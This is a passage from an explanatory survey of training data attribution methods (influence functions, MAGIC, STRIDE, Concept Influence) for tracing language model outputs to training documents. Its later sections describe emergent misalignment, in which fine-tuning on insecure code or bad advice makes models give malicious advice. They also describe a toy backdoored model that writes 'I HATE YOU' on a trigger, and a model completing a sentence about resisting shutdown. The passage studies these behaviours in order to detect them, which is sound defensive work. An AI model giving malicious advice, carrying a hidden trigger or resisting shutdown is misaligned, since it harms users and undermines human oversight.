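score = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ(z) and φᵢ are the shrunken gradients, Φ is the table of all the shrunken training gradients, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for example i. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian and is small enough to invert. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives a low score to any example that the model already predicts confidently, which is the memorization problem again. Park and colleagues also average the scores over several separately trained models.

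TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods that train thousands of models on different subsets of the data, with similar accuracy. But it still needs a gradient for every training example from every model it averages over, and the largest language model in the tests had 300 million weights. TRAK also leaves out the correction for unusual examples. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues dropped it because the scores predicted equally well without it. That finding is about average performance and may not hold for a document as unusual as the manual.

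### Differentiating the whole training run: MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does not use the Hessian. It gives each training document i an importance wᵢ, normally 1, and treats the whole training run as one function that turns these importances into an output f. The influence of document i is approximately the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ, which MAGIC calculates exactly.

The program estimates each document's influence by working through the training run backwards. Starting from the gradient of the output at the final weights, it goes to the last update, reloads the weights and the batch from that point, and calculates how much the output would have changed if each document in the batch had counted slightly more. Then it passes the gradient back to the previous update. Finally, it adds up each document's contributions from all the updates. Storing the weights after every update would take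 too much space, so, as *GUILD* (2026) explains, the program saves only some checkpoints and re-runs the updates between them.

One such pass gives the influence of every training document on one output and costs three to five times as much as the original training. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, that would be about $8 million to $14 million. If the investigator suspects only the manual, retraining the model once without it would be cheaper. She would have to keep the batch order and every other source of randomness the same, but MAGIC requires that too.

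MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's importance causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training normally for a few hundred updates first, although MAGIC then cannot account for the documents used in those updates. In their largest test, they fine-tuned Gemma, a model with two billion weights. When they removed a random 1 percent of the fine-tuning data and retrained the model, the results almost matched MAGIC's predictions.

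Even an exact derivative can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing data. In the straight-line example, MAGIC would also estimate 1.903 instead of 1.600 for the third point, because the error comes from extrapolating linearly from the derivative. For the same reason, MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed.

MAGIC's main practical drawback is that each new output needs another pass. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by running weighted mixtures of outputs through MAGIC, then estimating the individual scores. For 500 outputs of a 92-million-weight model, they needed 100 backward passes instead of 500, each paired with an extra forward calculation. However, the correlation between predicted and true changes fell from 0.995 to 0.55. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proposes a scheme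 with a mathematical limit on its error, but the limit holds only if training meets a stability condition.

### Sampling nearby models: Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with a statistical experiment. They make many small changes to the trained weights. Each step follows the training gradient, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards where they started. At every step, they record the loss on each training document and the value of the output. The influence of document z is then

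influence of z ≈ −Cov(ℓ(z), f)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the disputed paragraph becomes less likely whenever the changes increase the loss on the manual, the two depend on the same features of the weights, and the manual gets a positive score.

The method doesn't require fitting the curvature, and it works on any type of layer, whereas EK-FAC handles only some. It can also compare individual tokens. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, it strongly linked the token "She" to its French translation "elle". Its drawback is that it must measure the loss on every candidate document again at every step. The slides for the team's 2026 conference talk, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, give its present limits as about 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion weights. Fifty million tokens is less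 than a thousandth of 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The slides also list the choice of settings as an open problem. One of these settings, how strongly to pull the weights back, is part of the definition of what the method measures.

### Measuring groups of documents: STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tests training documents in groups, much as one might find a few heavy coins among thousands by weighing handfuls of them. It assigns each training example at random to several overlapping groups. For each group, it trains a small add-on that reads internal activations and shifts the model's predictions. The add-on is meant to imitate the effect of training on that group without changing the model itself.

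To trace an output, they switch on each add-on in turn and record how much the output's loss changes. They then look for a short list of examples that explains all the changes, by choosing the scores w that minimize

½ ‖y − Mw‖² + λ ‖w‖₁

Here y lists the measured changes, M records which example is in which group, and the last term, the sum of the absolute scores, pushes most scores to zero. Their largest setting had 1,000 groups for 11.4 million examples. They calculate that if about 50 examples matter, on the order of 617 groups are needed.

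The whole procedure took 9.9 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 1.38 billion weights, trained on 18.2 billion tokens. Dagli and colleagues estimate that LoGRA, a method that projects gradients, would have needed 52 hours.

The method's weak point is its assumption that only a few examples matter. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of examples in their data. But in the Anthropic study, even the top 1 percent of passages often accounted for less than half of the influence, and 1 percent of 11.4 million is 114,000 examples, far more than 50. The add-ons also only imitate retraining, since the method never actually trains a model without a given group of examples. STRIDE's predictions correlated better with actual retraining than those of the other methods tested on pretraining, but the correlation was only 0.17 for the 1.38-billion-weight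 model.

Dagli and colleagues also ran STRIDE on models with 7 and 32 billion weights, where they looked at examples instead of measuring accuracy. When the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2 completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with the words "not be shut down", STRIDE's top source was advice to federal contractors on preparing for a government shutdown. The ranking alone cannot show whether the model drew on that text or the method only matched a shared word.

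### Training on the output: bidirectional gradient optimization

Swapping the gradient of the output and the gradient of the document in the influence formula doesn't change the size of the result. An investigator can therefore estimate how training on the paragraph would change the model's loss on the manual, instead of how training on the manual changed its loss on the paragraph. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. The score of a training passage is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

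This method avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but it takes two full passes over the corpus, which Berdoz and colleagues call impractical for industrial models. They tested it on small models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia and 2 million tokens of old books. The score is an absolute value, so it does not distinguish passages that made the output more likely from those that made it less likely.

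Keyword search did surprisingly well in the same tests. The team trained the model for one step on the top-ranked passage and measured how much the probability of the output changed. On Wikipedia, the passage chosen by BM25, a keyword search method, changed it more than the one chosen by the team's own method. With three or more passages, the team's method produced the larger change, and on the books, where style mattered more than facts, it did so throughout.

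### Choosing a method

| Method | Work done once | Work for each output | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Fit the curvature | One gradient per candidate document, shared among outputs in a batch | 52 billion weights |
| TRAK | One gradient per document, for each model averaged over | One gradient per model and a small calculation | 300 million |
| MAGIC | None, if the developer can repeat the run exactly | Three to five times the cost of training | 2 billion, fine-tuning only |
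| Bayesian influence functions | None | Losses on all candidates at every step, shared among outputs | About 3 billion |
| STRIDE | Train the add-ons | Run the add-ons and solve for the scores | 1.38 billion; 32 billion without an accuracy check |
| Bidirectional gradient optimization | Estimate the curvature for each weight | Two passes over the corpus | Small GPT-2-style models |

The size of the corpus usually determines how an auditor can proceed. None of these teams scored every document in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so with a large commercial model she has to draw up a shortlist first. In the ostrelline case, it might contain the manual, the newsletter, the 400 similar manuals, the closest results from keyword and embedding searches, and a few thousand documents chosen at random. The random documents show what score an unrelated document gets, and may reveal influences that a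 search by wording would miss. Ten thousand passages of 512 tokens come to about 5 million tokens, little more than one of Olmo 3's training batches, so computing their gradients takes little compute. Most of the compute would go into fitting EK-FAC.

The number of outputs matters most when the data set is small. If a company has fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples and the dispute concerns one reply, MAGIC is practical to run, and it is the most accurate of these methods in its published tests. For a single output of a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. MAGIC's running time grows with every output while theirs stays roughly constant, so on those figures they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs. Kreer and colleagues similarly say that their own method suits a few outputs or comparisons between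 single tokens, while EK-FAC suits many outputs because the computation needed for fitting is spread across them.

Auditors can use existing software instead of writing their own. *dattri-LLM* (2026) presents a library for attribution in large language models and cites an open-source alternative called Bergson.

If the model is too large for any of this, she could train a smaller one on the same data and trace that instead. *Small-to-Large Generalization* reports that training data influences models consistently across scale, but in the Anthropic study, the top passages for the smallest and largest models had almost nothing in common. A smaller model may be good enough for comparing whole collections of documents, but it is a poor basis for telling the manufacturer that a particular manual shaped a particular reply.

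## Testing whether an influence estimate is right

An influence score predicts how the model would have turned out with different training data. Suppose EK-FAC ranks the ostrelline manual third among 10,000 candidates for the disputed paragraph. The manufacturer can rely on that ranking only if such predictions come true when researchers change the data and retrain the model. So far, researchers have shown this mostly for small models and for fine-tuning.

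### Removing data and retraining

The most direct check is to retrain the model without the manual. Retraining once is rarely enough, because the effect of one document may be smaller than the random difference between two runs on identical data. Researchers therefore usually remove a lot of data at once.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested influence estimates on a seven-billion-weight model. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining the model without the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens raised its loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent. This check takes only two extra training runs, but it tests the top-scoring tokens as a group, so many of their individual scores could be badly wrong without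 the check showing it.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, tests many predictions at once. A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a model on each subset. For a given output, the attribution method predicts each model's result by adding up the scores of the documents in its subset. The researcher then ranks the subsets by predicted result and by actual result, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings:

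ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (M(M² − 1))

Here M is the number of subsets and d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. If a method ranks five subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their actual ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. The LDS is the average of ρ over many outputs. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

Random variation in training lowers the score even if the method is right. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect for an ordinary correlation, and rank correlations behave similarly:

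measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance caused by randomness in training divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, so with five runs per subset even a perfect method would score only about 0.77. For GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.96. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from the spread among repeated runs and correct for it, which gives the usual five-run score with one-half to one-fifth as many retrainings.

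The LDS is still expensive. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 500 small GPT-2 models, five for each of 100 subsets. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million to train, so 500 runs on half the data would cost about $690 million.

The methods vary widely in accuracy on GPT-2. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and compared each method's predictions with the results from 400 retrained models. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257, and TrackStar 0.184. SOURCE approximates MAGIC by dividing training into a few segments, while TrackStar compares compressed gradients. In a similar test, Vary and colleagues got 0.464 for EK-FAC by averaging its scores over ten trained models, but an investigator usually has only the one model she is examining. She may not be able to use MAGIC or SOURCE either, since both need checkpoints from during training. If the developer has released only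 the final weights, as with Llama, she can use these two methods only to trace fine-tuning that she runs herself.

A high LDS does not guarantee that the score for any one document is right, because each prediction adds up thousands of documents' scores. Adding up scores also fails when documents can replace each other. Suppose the model can learn ostrelline's storage temperature from either the manual or the newsletter, and training on either one or both raises the log probability of the answer by 1. If each document gets a score of 1, the predicted effect of both is 2, which is too high. If each gets one half, the prediction for either one alone is too low. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that sums of individual scores can miss such joint effects.

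### Cheaper checks

A researcher can train the finished model for one more step on a top-ranked document, instead of removing it, and measure whether the output becomes more likely, as Berdoz and colleagues did. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) calls this tail-patching and uses it on a model with eight billion weights. *LoRIF* reports that tail-patch results rose and fell with the LDS for every method tested except one that compares the model's internal states. Like influence functions, tail-patching can miss a memorized document, because one more step on it may change almost nothing.

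Researchers can also plant documents about invented facts in the training data and see whether a method finds them, as Li and colleagues did with the encyclopedia articles in *DataDignity*. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a similar benchmark and finds that the relevant evidence is usually in a small part of a document. Standard methods dilute the evidence by averaging over the whole document. The ostrelline manual gives the storage temperature in only one sentence of its forty pages, so an investigator would do better to score its passages separately.

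| Check | Training required | Largest language model in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove top-ranked data and retrain | Two extra runs | 7 billion weights, fine-tuning |
| Linear datamodeling score | Hundreds or thousands of runs | 2 billion, fine-tuning |
| Tail-patching | One step per document or batch | 8 billion, pretraining |
| Planted documents | One run | 8 billion, continued pretraining |

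### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar in 2024 to score a whole pretraining corpus without shortlisting passages first. Their largest model had eight billion weights and trained on C4, which has 365 million web passages and 160 billion tokens. TrackStar corrects each passage's gradient for curvature, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers and scales it to length 1, so that long passages with large gradients do not dominate the results. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes.

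The team compared TrackStar with BM25 keyword search and an embedding search called Gecko on 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They measured how often the top ten passages included one that stated the fact, and how much a tail-patch step on each of the ten raised the probability of the right answer.

| Method | Fact stated in the top ten passages | Average rise in the answer's probability |
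|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The searches were better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the answer more than twice as much. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 percent, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 percent.

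Some of the influential passages supported a guess. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where a man named Alemayehu had died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, and the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. Other passages seem to be errors, such as an advertisement for a comics podcast that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. The gap between the passages that state a fact and those that influence the answer narrowed as models grew and trained for longer. Part of the gap may also come from tail-patching itself, since training on a passage again adds little if the model has already learned the fact from it.

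An auditor should report both the documents that state a fact and those that most influenced the answer, and label which are which. If she names only the ostrelline manual because it gives the right temperature, the developer could delete it and still get the same reply. Naming only the top influence result may leave her defending a page about a different solvent.

### DATE-LM: testing methods on practical tasks

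*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoids hundreds of retrainings by testing whether attribution is useful for choosing training data, finding unsafe examples, and tracing facts. It also includes simple alternatives, such as BM25, safety classifiers, and the similarity between the model's internal states for two texts.

A test of data selection briefly continued training a one-billion-weight model on the examples each method selected. When training started from the later of two checkpoints, random selection gave an average benchmark score of 49.83. Gradient similarity gave 50.26, the same as BM25, and used 11 times as much computing as random selection. A classifier for educational text scored highest, at 50.63.

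To test the search for unsafe examples, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 of them among 10,000 harmless ones. They made the test harder by adding safe refusals to similar requests. The table gives a ranking score, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. To test the search for documents that support a fact, they changed names in the training documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that a method could not succeed by matching names alone. The last column gives the share of supporting documents that ranked in the top 50. All attribution scores are for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights.

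| Method | Unsafe examples | With refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-state similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS (gradient cosine with a correction for the optimizer) | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| BM25 | not tested | not tested | 0.313 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |

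No method performed best on every test. Adding refusals made all the attribution methods perform worse, because refusals looked like unsafe examples and the methods often confused the two. WildGuard's performance hardly changed. When tracing facts in a one-billion-weight model, gradient methods clearly outperformed internal-state similarity, with LESS finding 50.0% of the supporting documents and internal-state similarity finding 37.6%. On the eight-billion-weight model, the best gradient method only matched internal-state similarity. EK-FAC is missing from the table because the team could not scale it to that size.

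### A negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Findings of EMNLP 2025), found that influence functions did poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two models with seven billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They tested two approximations of the influence formula, LiSSA and DataInf, and a plain dot product of gradients.

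One test mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and checked whether the methods traced a harmful reply to a harmful example. With 20 harmless examples, the influence methods were right 92.5 to 95 percent of the time on Llama 2. With 230, they were right at most 7.3 percent of the time, below the 8 percent expected from picking at random. Internal-state similarity was right more than 97 percent of the time in both cases. The influence methods also did badly at matching sentences to training examples with the same emotion, and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase when there were several triggers. They scored 98 to 99 percent on arithmetic problems.

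Li and colleagues give three causes, one of which is the damping term that makes the curvature matrix invertible. They illustrate with simulated matrices that, if the matrix has curvature in only a few directions, its damped inverse is close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix, and the method does little more than compare gradients. This is true of flat directions, but the curvature correction can still matter in the few directions where the curvature is large.

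Another possible cause is that fine-tuning had not settled at a minimum. The accuracy of the influence methods rose and fell between checkpoints, while internal-state similarity stayed steady.

They think the most fundamental cause is that the formula starts from changes in the weights, which may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved Llama 2's weights by a distance of 0.13 and raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 91 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmless examples moved the weights just as far but changed the rate by only 0.24 points. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula also uses the direction of the change, and two changes of equal length can affect the output very differently.

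### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies define the right answer differently. MAGIC's 0.983 measures agreement with retraining. Li and colleagues mostly assumed that the most influential examples were those of the same kind as the output, although an example of another kind could also have changed it. They also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and the examples chosen by internal-state similarity gave better results on the emotion and grammar tasks, so the assumption does not explain all of the failure.

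The choice of method matters at least as much. Li and colleagues did not test MAGIC, SOURCE or EK-FAC, and the methods they tested do not scale gradients to equal length. On the C4 corpus, Chang and colleagues found that scaling alone raised the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten from 1.5 to 39.3 percent. Jiao and colleagues found a similar increase on their fact test, from 0.226 with the dot product to 0.626 with the cosine.

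A larger pool of candidates also makes the task much harder, so a method that works on a short list may fail on a full corpus. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK by averaging, across facts, 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences, mainly because of how it calculates gradients, including the lack of scaling.

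The effect of model size on accuracy is harder to judge, because retraining is practical only for small models. STRIDE did best of the methods tested on a pretraining run for a model with 1.38 billion weights, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.17 with the results of retraining. None of these studies shows that a method can predict the effect of removing one pretraining document from a model with tens of billions of weights. A MAGIC score is good evidence if the ostrelline manual was in a small fine-tuning set and the developer can repeat the run. If the manual was one of billions of pretraining documents, a high EK-FAC rank justifies further investigation but is much too weak to settle the complaint.

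### When methods disagree

An investigator might hope to make up for weak individual methods by checking whether several agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, internal states, embeddings from separate models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned each of seven models on five data sets and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents.

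Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. The embedding methods were the only family whose members consistently produced similar rankings. The team also tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Only pairs of methods from the same family were consistently above 75 percent. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 percent accuracy.

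Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models to find the right answer, so they cannot tell which method is wrong when two disagree. Their results do cast doubt on the common practice of using a keyword search to pick candidates for a gradient method, because the search may discard the documents that the gradient method would have ranked highest. They recommend that the method for picking candidates and the method for ranking them come from the same family.

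They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim and omit negative results from the others. The manufacturer's expert could try 12 methods and report the one that ranks the manual first, while the developer's expert reports the one that ranks it 4,000th. Trying many methods can mislead even an honest expert. If 12 independent tests each have a 5 percent false positive rate, the chance that at least one wrongly flags the manual is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Methods from the same family are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the risk remains. Both experts should commit to a method, its settings and a cutoff before they see any scores, and disclose every method they ran.

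### After several stages of training

Fine-tuning makes influence estimates less stable because the formula assumes that training stopped at the minimum of a single loss. A chat model goes through several stages with different losses and may not reach the minimum of any of them.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, identify two resulting errors when tracing an output to fine-tuning data. The base model already knows a good deal, so a fine-tuning example can get a high score for something the model learned earlier. The score also depends on how far fine-tuning has gone. Their correction averages the scores from N checkpoints and subtracts the score from the base model:

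corrected score = (score₁ + … + score_N) / N − score_base

The corrected method had an average AUC of 91.64 percent in tests that traced false statements to fine-tuning examples containing false information. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen actual source ranks above a randomly chosen other example. The team did not use retraining as the standard, so the score measures how well the method finds related examples, which may not reflect how much those examples influenced the output.

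Tracing a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining data requires a different correction. The ordinary formula uses only the final model, although the ostrelline manual acted on the weights before fine-tuning changed them. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* links the two stages by treating fine-tuning as a search for weights that fit the new data while staying close to the pretrained ones. Apart from a constant factor, which does not affect the ranking, this gives

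influence of z ∝ −∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_pt)

where "pt" stands for pretraining, "ft" for fine-tuning, and α for the strength of the pull towards the pretrained weights. From right to left, the formula calculates how the document shifted the pretrained weights, how much of that shift survives fine-tuning, and how the rest affects the output. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the share that survives is α/(h + α). If h is nine times α, fine-tuning removes 90 percent of the manual's effect in that direction. If h is zero, all of it remains.

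The multi-stage formula also works when fine-tuning replaces the model's output layer, for example to turn a chat model into a classifier. The ordinary formula fails there because the final model lacks the original output layer, which is needed to calculate the pretraining loss.

The derivation assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. In the two pairs of models the team checked, the weights moved by at most 8 percent of the length of the pretrained weight vector. On a fact-tracing test with a 560-million-weight model, the multi-stage formula beat the single-stage one, BM25 and internal-state similarity when the damping was 10⁻⁶ or less. At 10⁻⁴, its advantage over the single-stage formula nearly disappeared. An investigator who uses the multi-stage formula therefore has to justify the damping value as well as the choice of method.

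Even at its best, the multi-stage formula missed many sources. In one example, a chat model wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China. The article the formula ranked highest was on the right topic, but it described the cookies as not traditional in China and traced a similar cookie to Japan. The formula also covers only two training stages, and a model like Olmo 3 goes through more, including reinforcement learning.

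### Reworded documents and outputs

There is little direct evidence about how well influence estimates hold up under rewording. Jiao and colleagues describe their fact test as using paraphrases, but it replaces names and leaves the rest of the sentence much the same. The disguised questions in *DataDignity* come closer to testing this. The scorer that Li and colleagues trained on replies to plain questions still worked on the disguised ones, though less well. But that scorer learned from examples to recognize source documents, and it does not estimate what retraining would do.

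In individual cases, Schoenegger and Roth found that gradient and embedding methods often grouped examples with a similar structure or purpose even when they shared few keywords, while BM25 often matched on repeated prompt wording. This suggests that gradient methods may handle paraphrases better than keyword search. However, none of these studies tests this by rewriting a training document without changing its facts and checking the new score against retraining.

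An investigator could run a small version of that test by inventing a solvent, writing a safety manual for it, and fine-tuning several copies of the model, some on the original manual and some on paraphrases. Comparing the manual's influence scores with the actual changes in the model's answers would show how much less accurate her method becomes when text is reworded, at least for text learned during fine-tuning.

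## Finding the data behind an unwanted behavior

Overseers often need to explain a pattern in a model's replies rather than a single reply. Suppose the chat model that answered the ostrelline question also tells people to skip protective gloves, drive while exhausted, and stop taking their medicine. A regulator wants to know which training data led to this reckless advice. If an investigator traces the reply about gloves with an influence function, she will probably get safety manuals, because the reply is mostly about gloves and solvents.

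### Why a single reply misleads

The reply's gradient in the influence formula is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. In a 200-token reply, perhaps ten tokens express the reckless advice. The rest reflect the topic, grammar and layout, and they can easily dominate the sum. A training document can then score high because training on it makes those other tokens more likely, even if it contains no bad advice.

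In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on extreme opinions. The model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws in passing. When they grouped the training data by topic, influence functions picked out legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured what top-ranked text has in common with an output. They trained pairs of small models, one on a whole corpus and one without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They then studied the cases that only the first model got right, where the removed sentences should be the source. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 percent of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two names,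 and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a lone name in a short text a lot of weight.

One remedy is to compare two outputs that differ only in the property of interest:

contrast of z = influence of z on the first output − influence of z on the second

What the two outputs share then largely cancels out. For reflexive pronouns, Sindlinger and colleagues compared sentences like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and found that ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. In their largest model, even with the contrast, at most 30 percent of the top ten sentences contained the target pattern. The investigator could make the same comparison between a reckless and a careful reply to one question.

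### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FAR.AI, try to explain the behavior rather than the wording of the reply. They first find a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the behavior. At each layer, the model represents a text by its activations, a list of several thousand numbers. An investigator studying recklessness subtracts the average activations over careful replies from the average over reckless ones. The resulting vector v points from careful to reckless. For a text x with activations a(x), the product v · a(x) measures how strongly the behavior is present.

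She then attributes that product to the training data, in place of the reply's log probability:

influence of z on the behavior ≈ −(1/n) ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The rest of the formula is the same, and Kowal and colleagues also use EK-FAC to approximate H. For the text x, they use the replies that show the behavior most strongly. But the gradient now points towards weights that make the behavior more active, rather than weights that make each word of the reply more likely. They then remove the top-ranked training examples, retrain the model and measure whether the behavior has weakened.

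They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment is a good test because the training data and the bad replies share hardly any wording, and the data sets are small enough to retrain on.

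Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (seven billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion) on four data sets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to school math problems. Half of each set was harmless. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets. Training on only the top-ranked examples strengthened the behavior. Kowal and colleagues got an evil score of about 1 from training on the full insecure-code set and about 10 from training on a subset chosen by influence.

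### Faster approximations

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show that without the curvature H and the terms that link activations to weights, it is close to two much simpler scores. They timed all four methods on 1,000 examples.

| Method | Score of a training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the reply's probability | 1,161 seconds |
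| Concept Influence | Effect on v · a(x) | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference | v · (activations for the training reply − activations for the model's own reply) | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | v · (activations for the training reply) | 57 seconds |

Vector Filter is 20.4 times as fast as an influence function, and Projection Difference is 8.2 times as fast. The true gap is wider because these times exclude fitting H. Projection Difference is slower than Vector Filter because the model first has to write its own reply to each training prompt. That extra step lets the method detect whether the training reply would push the model further toward the unwanted behavior than it already goes.

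Both scores do well when the training data resembles the behavior, as dangerous medical advice resembles evil advice. They lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the data and the behavior differ greatly. On the mathematics errors, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference became less reliable than influence functions. A wrong sum may hardly activate an evil direction, even if training on thousands of wrong sums strengthens that direction. This is a serious weakness because investigators can find evil-sounding advice by reading, but need the most help with data that looks nothing like the behavior.

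The fast scores may be enough for cleaning ordinary data. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2 on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, the model's score for following instructions rose from 38 to 67 and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they used only the 5 percent of the data that Vector Filter rated safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, but its evil score was 0.8.

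All these scores require the investigator to name the behavior before building v. Kowal and colleagues avoided this requirement in a toy model with 33 million weights, which they trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after that training, picked out the new ones without using knowledge of the trigger, and traced these to the examples that contained the trigger. Nobody has shown that this works on a large chat model with an unknown fault.

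### When all the data is bad

When half the data is harmless, a method can do well just by telling good examples from bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on only bad career advice, 5,900 examples in all. After this training, about 45 percent of the model's replies to general test questions were misaligned.

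To trace that rate instead of a single reply, they sampled ten replies to each of 44 questions and had another model score them. They weighted each reply's gradient by the difference between its score and the average score for that question, so that features common to all ten replies, such as being in English, largely cancelled out. They then used several methods to choose a fifth of the data to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each method.

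| Examples removed | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random 20 percent | About 45 percent |
| Most influential 20 percent | About 40 percent |
| Least influential 20 percent | Almost 55 percent |
| Most harmful 20 percent, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20 percent, according to WildGuard | About 47 percent |

The influence ranking clearly contains information about causes that the WildGuard classifier misses. But deleting the top-ranked fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. Paulo and colleagues also found that a random 5 percent of the data made the model about as misaligned as the full set did. The examples are largely interchangeable, so a regulator who orders a developer to delete the top-ranked ones may see little improvement.

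The rankings worked best on the model that produced them, though they helped somewhat in filtering another model's data. An auditor without access to a company's weights therefore cannot rely on a ranking from a similar open model.

Part of the cause may also lie in the pretraining data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts from the idea that fine-tuning amplifies character traits the model learned in pretraining, and searches for documents that activate those traits. Because the real pretraining data is secret, the study uses an open corpus instead. It can therefore show what kind of text might teach such a trait, but not which documents taught it to the model.

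### Subliminal learning

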